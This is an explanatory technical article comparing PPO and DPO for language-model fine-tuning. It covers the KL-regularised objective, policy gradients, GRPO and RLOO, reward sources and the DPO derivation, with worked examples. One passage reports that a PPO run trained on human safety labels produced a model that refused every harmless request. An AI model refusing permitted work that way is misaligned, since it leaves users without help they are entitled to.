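# PPO and DPO: which kinds of reward each can learn from, and at what cost

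## What do PPO and DPO do, and where does each get its training signal?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two methods for adjusting a language model that has already learned to predict text. PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model writes responses, a reward function scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. DPO trains on stored comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Although their inputs differ, both methods aim at the same mathematical objective, and developers often use the same human judgements for both.

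PPO is the older method. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI applied it to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a passage, trained a second network to predict those choices, and used PPO to train GPT-2 to maximise the second network's score. This method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated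 examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general requests with InstructGPT, and reported that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

DPO was a reaction to this complexity. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the same comparisons could train the language model directly, through an ordinary classification loss. Its experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, but DPO or a variant has since been used to train much larger ones, including Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that resembles PPO but needs one fewer network.

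### Stages and terms

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training is everything after that. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence, which begins with supervised fine-tuning. In this stage, the model imitates example responses written by people or a stronger model. PPO and DPO belong to the next stage, where the model learns from judgements of responses rather than from examples to imitate.

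The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning that here means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The *reference policy* is a frozen model that the policy should stay close to, normally the supervised model that training starts from.

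A *reward function* is any rule that gives a number to a prompt and a response. It might run a unit test or apply a sentiment classifier. A *reward model* is a reward function learned from data, usually from *preference pairs*, each of which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons over ratings because people in early trials struggled to give consistent, fine-grained numbers, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful.

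Getting from comparisons to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that a labeller prefers response y₁ to y₂ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-reward response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3. Training a reward model means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most likely. Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by shifting the scores so that their labellers' demonstrations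 averaged 0.

### The shared objective

Both methods aim at a policy that scores well without moving far from the reference policy. Written out, this is the *KL-regularised objective*:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference policy, averaged over prompts. For each prompt, it is the mean, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from its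 starting point to increase reward.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for using the penalty despite that drawback. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's responses similar to those on which the reward model was trained, where the scores are somewhat reliable. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only style, and also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

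PPO has a second restraint, which is easy to confuse with the pull towards a fixed reference policy. Schulman and colleagues designed the algorithm to keep each update close to the previous policy, so that one bad batch cannot ruin it. Many small updates can still add up to a large change. The pull towards the reference policy comes from the language-model objective, and DPO has it too.

The later sections also use this small example of the trade-off. Suppose β is 0.5 and a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0, so A and B are both good and C is worthless.

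| Policy | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Optimal | 0.647 | 0.318 | 0.035 | 0.933 | 0.124 | 0.871 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.693 | 0.653 |

The optimal policy nearly eliminates C but keeps B at about a third. Always answering A earns the most reward but scores lower on the objective than the unchanged reference policy, because it is so far from that policy. The optimum depends on β. At β = 0.1 it puts 0.82 on A and 0.18 on B, while at β = 5 it puts 0.52 on A, 0.31 on B and 0.17 on C, barely different from the reference policy. Bradley–Terry labellers with these rewards would prefer A to C 73% of the time and A to B only 52% of the time.

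### The two pipelines

To train a model with PPO on human preferences, the developer first samples several responses to each prompt from the supervised model and has people compare them. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The developer then trains a reward model on these pairs. The reward model is typically a copy of the supervised model with the output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

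PPO itself starts at this point. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole response, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty from the score. Another network, the *critic*, predicts the reward, and the *advantage* is the actual reward minus this prediction. PPO raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, limiting how much the policy changes at each step. The updated policy then writes the next batch of responses, and the cycle repeats.

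The prompts in this loop need no labels, and the reward model lets PPO train on far more responses than people have labelled. Ziegler and colleagues collected at most 60,000 human labels for a summarisation run, yet PPO trained on 2 million scored responses. The loop also does not depend on how the score is produced. In the same set of experiments, the reward came sometimes from a sentiment classifier and sometimes from a learned reward model, and a continuation with no full stop in the required place got −1. Another computable score can therefore replace the human comparisons without changes to the rest of the pipeline.

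DPO's pipeline is shorter than PPO's. The developer samples two responses per prompt from the reference policy, has people label the better one, and then trains the policy on the stored pairs. For each pair, the loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference policy, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. DPO needs no separate reward model or critic, and it generates no text during training.

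Developers often reuse public preference data instead of sampling new responses. This creates a mismatch with the reference policy if another model wrote the responses. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone and using the result as the reference policy.

DPO still uses a reward, but no separate network computes it. A response's *implicit reward* is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Fitting the policy to the preference pairs amounts to fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model. Lambert thinks people often misunderstand this, since DPO appears only to train a policy.

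### Three differences that travel together

Most comparisons of PPO and DPO are between two bundles, not just two algorithms, and three things in those bundles can vary separately.

One difference between PPO and DPO is the form of the training signal. PPO takes an *absolute* reward, which scores a response on its own, while DPO takes a *relative* reward, which only compares responses to the same prompt. This contrast is less clear in RLHF, where PPO's score comes from a reward model fitted to comparisons, which don't set a zero point for the score. It is clear when the score comes from a unit test, because a program that fails gets 0 whatever other programs the model might have written.

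PPO and DPO also differ in the age of the responses they train on. PPO uses responses that the current model has just produced (*on-policy* training), and DPO uses a stored dataset (*offline* training). Separately, the human labels behind a reward model can be fresh or stale. Ziegler and colleagues tested the effect of this by training two versions with PPO. For one they kept collecting comparisons of the improving policy's responses; for the other they used only comparisons of the original model's. Labellers saw practically no difference on the two style tasks. On Reddit summaries they preferred the version with fresh labels for 64% of posts, according to the paper's results table (its introduction gives 71%). This is weak evidence for the value of fresh labels, because repeat runs varied considerably, and the group warned that a corresponding gap on an automatic summary score could be largely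 noise.

The last is whether the reward is explicit. An explicit reward function can score a response that no person has seen. DPO's implicit reward can also score a new response, but that score is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so it isn't an independent assessment.

GRPO and iterative DPO show that a method can have some of these properties without the others. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores each one, and subtracts the group's average score, where PPO would subtract a critic's prediction. The standard version then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. GRPO therefore takes in absolute scores but updates the policy using relative ones. In the running example, a group containing B and C has an average reward of 0.45, so B's reward of 0.9 is 0.45 above average. In a group of A and B, the average is 0.95, so the same reward is below average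 and B becomes less likely. Under PPO, a critic that had learned the reference policy's average of 0.77 would give B an advantage of 0.13 in both cases.

*Iterative DPO* keeps DPO's pairwise loss but generates new pairs each round. The latest version of the model writes responses, a reward function or a judge (often another language model) labels them, and DPO trains on the result before the next round. Lambert describes such online variants as a response to a suspected weakness of ordinary DPO, which is that its training signal comes from text written by other or earlier models.

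| Method | Signal | Responses | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Absolute: one score per response | Fresh | Explicit |
| GRPO | Absolute scores, made relative within a group | Fresh | Explicit |
| DPO | Relative: labelled pairs | Stored | Implicit |
| Iterative DPO | Relative: labelled pairs | Fresh in each round | Implicit in the loss; a reward function or judge supplies the labels |

PPO and DPO differ in every column, and some of those differences remain even when both use the same data. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) controlled more than most comparisons by giving both methods the same starting model and the same preference pairs. PPO's policy still learned from its own fresh responses, scored by a separate reward model, while DPO's learned only from the stored pairs. A difference in their results could therefore come from the freshness of the responses,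 the reward model or the loss. Comparing PPO with iterative DPO that uses the same reward function to label its pairs is a more informative test of what the form of the signal contributes.

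## Why can PPO learn from any score that can be computed?

PPO can use almost any score because its update needs only the score's value, which determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of a response. The mathematics behind this, called the *policy gradient*, is older than PPO, and several simpler algorithms also use it.

### The policy gradient

It is easiest to leave the KL penalty out at first. For one prompt x, a policy with parameters θ (the model's weights) has an expected reward of

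$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

To improve the policy, training needs the gradient of J, meaning the direction in which to change θ so that J rises fastest. The parameters appear only in the probabilities. Changing the model's weights changes how often it writes a given response, but the response itself still earns the same score. The derivative therefore falls on π alone:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

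Nobody can compute this sum directly, because it runs over every possible response. The log-derivative identity, ∇π = π ∇log π, turns it into an average over responses that the policy writes itself:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

A training program can estimate this average from a sample of responses. For each response, it backpropagates through the language model to compute ∇log π, the direction that makes the response more likely, then multiplies this direction by the reward. The program must evaluate r but never differentiates it, so r can be a black box.

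This is useful because many good measures of text have no derivative. A unit test returns only pass or fail, so its result can't improve slightly in response to a slight change in the program. A learned reward model is a neural network and has derivatives, but PPO uses only its output score.

### Advantages and the critic

Multiplying each update by the raw reward works poorly. In the running example, the rewards are 1.0 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C. Sampling A or B raises that response's probability by almost the same amount. Sampling C changes nothing, so C becomes less likely only because A and B become more likely.

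The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* from each reward, a number that does not depend on which response the policy wrote. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1, which makes the average of ∇log π zero. The natural baseline is the expected reward, which is 0.77 for the reference policy. The multipliers then become the advantages, which are +0.23 for A, +0.13 for B and −0.77 for C.

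The baseline reduces noise. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per response, and a softmax converts these numbers into probabilities. The average push on A's number is 0.115 with or without the baseline, but the standard deviation of the push from a single sampled response is 0.42 without the baseline and 0.16 with it.

PPO's critic supplies the baseline. It learns by minimising the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that follow. For language models, PPO treats each token as an action and the prompt plus the tokens so far as a *state*, so the critic predicts the final reward from every partial response. The score arrives only with the last token, so PPO has to estimate how much each earlier token contributed to it.

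It does this with *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE). Let V(s_t) be the critic's prediction before token t, and r_t the reward attached to that token. With no discounting of later rewards, which is the usual choice for language models, the formulas are

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Each δ is the change in the critic's forecast caused by one token. Suppose a three-token response receives a final reward of 1.0, and the critic predicts 0.77 before the first token, 0.60 after it and 0.95 after the second. The three δ values are −0.17, +0.35 and +0.05. At λ = 0 these are the advantages, so PPO makes the first token less likely even though the response scored well. At λ = 1 each advantage is the final reward minus the forecast at that point, which gives +0.23, +0.40 and +0.05. Lowering λ reduces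 noise but makes the advantages depend more on the critic's forecasts being right and less on the actual reward.

For language models, the critic's forecasts may not help much. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) varied λ while training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue preferences. Reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased. They argue that a pre-trained model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so the noise that GAE was designed to suppress is already modest.

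### The clipped objective and the KL penalty

PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, the policy that wrote the batch is no longer quite the policy in training. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ_t, the new probability of a token divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, and maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

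The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2. If A were a single token with probability 0.5, the objective would stop rewarding increases beyond 0.6. For C, which has a negative advantage, it would stop rewarding reductions below 0.16. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, it caps only changes in the direction the advantage favors. If an earlier step had mistakenly cut A's probability to 0.3, the unclipped term would be smaller, and its gradient would still raise A's probability.

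On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored each variant on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same algorithm without a clip or penalty averaged −0.39. The clip seems to matter much less for language models. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it was active on average for less than 5% of the loss in each batch, and that turning it off did not noticeably change learning. Lian (2025) points out in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* that the clip removes the incentive to move further but cannot guarantee that the new policy stays within the range.

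The pull towards the reference policy enters through the reward. Every token carries a small penalty, and the last token also carries the score of the whole response:

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Summed over the response, this gives r(x,y) minus β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. The program can treat this penalised reward as a constant too, even though the penalty depends on θ. Differentiating the penalty adds only a multiple of the average of ∇log π, which is zero.

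In the running example, the policy starts out identical to the reference policy, so the penalty is zero. At the optimum for β = 0.5, A's probability has risen to 0.647, and a penalty of 0.129 reduces its reward to 0.871. B's penalty is 0.029, which also leaves it with 0.871. C, now much rarer than under the reference policy, gets a bonus of 0.871 on top of its reward of 0. Because all three penalised rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy stops changing.

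### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

The policy gradient can learn from any computable score without PPO's additions. REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, uses the gradient almost as derived above. It treats the whole response as one action and multiplies ∇log π by the penalised reward minus a baseline, which can be the average of all past rewards. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt, and each response's baseline is the average reward of the *other* responses. Zeng and colleagues note that this gives an unbiased estimate of the advantage without keeping a critic in memory.

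GRPO is closer to PPO. It keeps the probability ratio and the clip but replaces the critic's advantage with a group-based one. Lambert notes two other practical differences. The standard implementation puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, and developers often sample far more responses per prompt because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other responses to the same prompt.

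The table shows the multipliers at the start of training if the policy happens to write A, B and C once each.

| Method | What it subtracts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | Nothing | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| PPO, accurate critic | Predicted reward, 0.77 | +0.23 | +0.13 | −0.77 |
| RLOO | Average of the other two | +0.55 | +0.40 | −0.95 |
| GRPO | Group average, then divides by the standard deviation | +0.82 | +0.59 | −1.41 |

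All four methods evaluate the reward without differentiating it, so they accept the same black-box rewards. They differ in how they process the resulting score. RLOO's multipliers are 1.5 times the gap between each reward and the group average, while GRPO's division can discard information. A group of A and B, whose rewards differ by 0.1, gives advantages of +1 and −1, and so does a group of B and C, whose rewards differ by 0.9. With two responses per prompt, GRPO therefore preserves only which response scored higher. Lian cites work that connects this two-response version to DPO.

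GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, and its original loss averages over the tokens in each response. Each token in a correct 100-token answer therefore gets ten times the weight of a token in a correct 1,000-token answer. This favours short correct answers.

Ahmadian and colleagues report that plain REINFORCE beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3% across their models and datasets. They used only learned reward models, so the result may not hold for other rewards. It does suggest that PPO's critic and clip help keep training stable, and that some settings need this help less than others. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes large-scale training without a critic, using GRPO on prompts for coding, mathematics, writing, role-playing and question answering.

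### Rewards in use

Policy-gradient methods usually get their scores from a learned reward model, with InstructGPT the best-known example, but they need one only when no better source of scores exists. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that a ground-truth reward can go straight into the objective, making the reward model unnecessary.

Programming contests offer such a reward because unit tests can check whether a program works. Xu and colleagues used PPO to train a 34-billion-parameter model on contest problems. It solved 22.4% of them when allowed ten submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters. The two systems had different base models, so the gap is weak evidence about PPO in particular, but the result shows that the approach works on hard problems. In mathematics,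 the check is often simpler. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses GRPO with a reward of 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the stored one and 0 otherwise.

**Rules and rubrics.** A reward can also come from written rules that another language model applies. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke OpenAI-style refusal guidelines into yes-or-no statements such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A grader model reads each response and gives the probability that each statement is true. The total reward adds a weighted sum of these probabilities, φ_i, to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

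$$R_{\mathrm{tot}} = R_{\mathrm{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Each type of request has about 20 terms. To set their weights, Mu and colleagues generated good and bad responses to each prompt, then chose the weights that made the total reward rank them correctly. Choosing the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labeled only 518 responses, which the team used to refine the grader's instructions.

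The team compared this reward with a reward model trained partly on human safety labels, using PPO in both cases. In a blind human evaluation, the model trained with the rule-based reward avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and needless refusals in 97.0%. The model trained with the human-label reward avoided unsafe content in 100% of cases but needless refusals in only 84.7%. The evaluators were members of the research team. Human safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training set, so more labels might have improved its results.

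The failures of the human-label version show why a direct reward is attractive. In its first PPO run, the model refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The labelled comparisons had included too few bad refusals of harmless requests, so the reward model never learned that refusing could be wrong. Putting the rules directly into the reward skips the step where this information was lost.

The same experiment also used rubric grading, in which a model judges a response against written criteria. In one variant, Mu and colleagues used the rule-based score without the reward model on safety prompts, and needless refusals rose slightly. They also observed that models answer narrow yes-or-no questions more accurately than they apply a long policy to a whole response. The grader still has to be capable, since the largest one judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 43.8%.

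**Step-level scores.** A single score at the end of a long mathematical solution does not distinguish the correct steps from the mistake that made the answer wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of GRPO with outcome rewards. PPO's formula can include a score at any token, through r_t. *DeepSeekMath* compared outcome scores with step-level scores for GRPO, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains how the step-level version works. GRPO normalises the step scores, then gives each token the sum of the scores for its own step and all later steps. If three steps have normalised scores of +0.6, +0.4 and −1.2, tokens in the first step get −0.2, those in the second get −0.8, and those in the faulty third step get the largest penalty, −1.2.

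**Rewards with a constraint.** Some goals are limits rather than things to maximise. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked labellers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. The cost model learned from comparisons and from labels marking each response as safe or unsafe. Comparisons alone cannot fix a meaningful zero for the cost, but these labels can, so a positive cost means the response is harmful. PPO then maximises the reward subject to a limit on the average cost.

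In practice PPO receives the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is a multiplier unrelated to the λ in GAE. Training raises λ while the average cost is over the limit and lowers it when the average is within the limit. The score for an identical response therefore changes during training, but PPO can still learn from it because the policy gradient uses only the current score. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed multipliers, from 0.01 to 100. Training with the extreme values sacrificed one goal for the other, and GPT-4 rated even the models trained with moderate values below the one trained with the adjustable multiplier.

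After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Each round also added new labels, and the later ones added prompts written to provoke failures, so the drop can't be attributed to the constraint alone. The constraint also limits only the *average* cost. The team first required that no response be harmful, but replaced that rule because reinforcement learning could not easily enforce it. A later paper, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), develops a DPO-style method for constraints of this kind, so they don't require PPO.

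### Limits on the choice of reward

PPO can learn from any score that is a single number and that a program can compute for responses the model writes during training. An archive of star ratings on old responses doesn't qualify unless someone first trains a model to predict the ratings. Scoring by a panel of human experts is impractical, because PPO may need millions of scores. The score can be noisy, since the gradient depends on its average, but it must vary between responses. PPO learns little from a reward that almost no response earns.

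#### Scale and offset

The size of the rewards matters too. If every reward in the running example is multiplied by 10 while β stays at 0.5, the order of the responses is unchanged, but the optimal probability of A rises from 0.65 to 0.92, B falls from 0.32 to 0.08, and C falls to almost zero. Multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by 10, so a developer who swaps one reward function for another has to set β again. Scale also matters when scores are added together, as in Mu and colleagues' total reward, where the weights have to put the rule-based terms on the reward model's scale. GRPO avoids part of this problem because it divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any common multiplier before the KL penalty is applied.

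Adding a constant to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can still change how PPO reaches it. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if, for each prompt, they differ only by a constant, which cannot be determined from Bradley–Terry labels. The paper proves that PPO can make different updates for two equivalent rewards, even when it starts from the same critic and the same batch of responses.

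Suppose the critic initially predicts 0 and someone adds 10 to every reward. The advantages become 11, 10.9 and 10, so PPO raises the probability of whatever it samples, including the worthless C. Once the critic has learned to predict 10.77, the advantages return to +0.23, +0.13 and −0.77. The criticism therefore matters most early in training, or when the constant varies from prompt to prompt and the critic has to learn offsets unrelated to quality.

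Their alternative, P3O, samples two responses to each prompt and uses the difference between their rewards. It rests on a rearrangement of the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The equation holds for any reward, including a unit test. So even with an absolute reward, the policy learns, on average, only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. An absolute reward is still distinctive because a program can score each response alone and the sizes of the differences are preserved. P3O is still sensitive to scale, since larger differences produce larger updates.

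GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons on a dialogue dataset. P3O also drops the critic and updates on whole responses instead of tokens, so Wu and colleagues' result does not show how much the offset alone worsened PPO's results.

#### Preferences without a score

*Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) studies problems where an optimiser can only compare options in pairs, because no natural score exists. It shows three very different functions, one of them discontinuous, that rank every pair of points identically, so choosing any one of them as the score adds information that the comparisons don't contain.

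PPO would use that added information. If B's reward in the running example were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the ranking would still be A, B, C, but B's optimal probability would drop from 0.32 to 0.09. Bradley–Terry labels preserve some of this information, because how often people prefer one response indicates how large the gap in reward is. Scheinberg and Xiong assume that comparisons are always correct, so the better response wins every time, however large or small the gap.

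Intransitive preferences are worse, because no score fits them. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A matching reward would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three responses the same score, so the reward doesn't lead PPO to favour any of them.

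#### Goals for a set of responses

A reward r(x,y) also cannot express a goal that belongs to several responses together, such as diversity. Whether another copy of A adds variety depends on how often the policy already writes A, so A has no fixed diversity score. The log-derivative identity still applies if the program samples a set of k responses and gives the whole set one score, f:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f(y_1,\dots,y_k)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[f(y_1,\dots,y_k)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big]$$

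For pairs, f might be 1 if the two responses differ and 0 if they match. The reference policy in the running example would average 0.62. Like any other reward, f can be a black box, but standard PPO scores responses one at a time, so the developer has to change both the sampling and the baseline.

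## Why does DPO need pairs of responses?

For two reasons, DPO cannot train on a score for a single response. First, its derivation rewrites the reward in terms of the policy, which leaves an unknown term that cancels only in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Second, it fits the policy with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that one response is preferred to another.

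### The optimal policy

The derivation starts from the KL-regularised objective. For a single prompt, the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so it can go inside the same average as the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Maximising this is the same as minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can join π_ref in the denominator. The product π_ref exp(r/β) does not sum to 1 over all responses, but dividing it by its sum, the *partition function* Z(x), gives a proper probability distribution:

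$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The policy being trained appears only in the second term. That term reaches its best value, zero, only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. The result holds for any reward function, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work.

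In the running example, β is 0.5 and the rewards for A, B and C are 1.0, 0.9 and 0, so the exponential factors are 7.39, 6.05 and 1. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 3.69, 1.81 and 0.20, which sum to Z = 5.71. Dividing by Z gives the optimal policy's probabilities from the earlier table, 0.647, 0.318 and 0.035. The value of β log Z is 0.871, which is also the optimal policy's score on the objective.

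Nobody can compute Z this way for a real language model. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues, so there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token responses. There is also no shortcut that works for all rewards, though some later methods estimate Z or, like *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), transform the rewards so that Z has a known value.

### The term that cancels

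Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward, which a program can compute for any policy by running that policy and the reference policy on the response. The second term is unknown, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. In the running example, the implicit rewards are 0.129 for A, 0.029 for B and −0.871 for C. Adding 0.871 to each recovers the original rewards.

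A single score is not enough to train on because, with this term unknown, it does not determine whether a response should become more or less likely. Suppose a dataset records only that A earned 1.0. If B and C would each have earned 2.0, the optimal probability of A falls from its starting value of 0.5 to 0.12. If they would also have earned 1.0, it stays at 0.5, and with the rewards in the running example it rises to 0.647.

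PPO faces the same problem and handles it with the critic's baseline. Rafailov and colleagues interpret β log Z as a "soft" value function of the reference policy, which is an average reward that gives extra weight to high rewards. It is 0.871 in the example, compared with an ordinary average of 0.77. DPO needs no baseline because it subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

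The right-hand side can be computed without knowing Z. For A and C, it is 0.129 − (−0.871) = 1.0, the true difference in reward. For A and B it is 0.1, and for B and C it is 0.9.

The two responses must answer the same prompt for β log Z to cancel. Suppose every response to a second prompt earns a reward of 0. The optimal policy for that prompt is the reference policy, so every implicit reward is also 0. B's implicit reward is only 0.029 higher than theirs, although its true reward is 0.9 higher. The missing 0.871 is the difference in β log Z between the two prompts. The cancellation can also fail in multi-turn tasks, where two attempts from the same prompt can lead to different situations.

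### The loss

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the expression above can replace it directly. Training then looks for the policy that makes the recorded labels most likely. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

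The loss has no place for a reward. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, make this easy to see by writing the label explicitly. Let d be the difference in implicit reward between the first and second response, and let I be 1 if the labeller preferred the first and 0 otherwise. The loss for one pair is then

$$-\big[\,I\log\sigma(d) + (1-I)\log\sigma(-d)\,\big]$$

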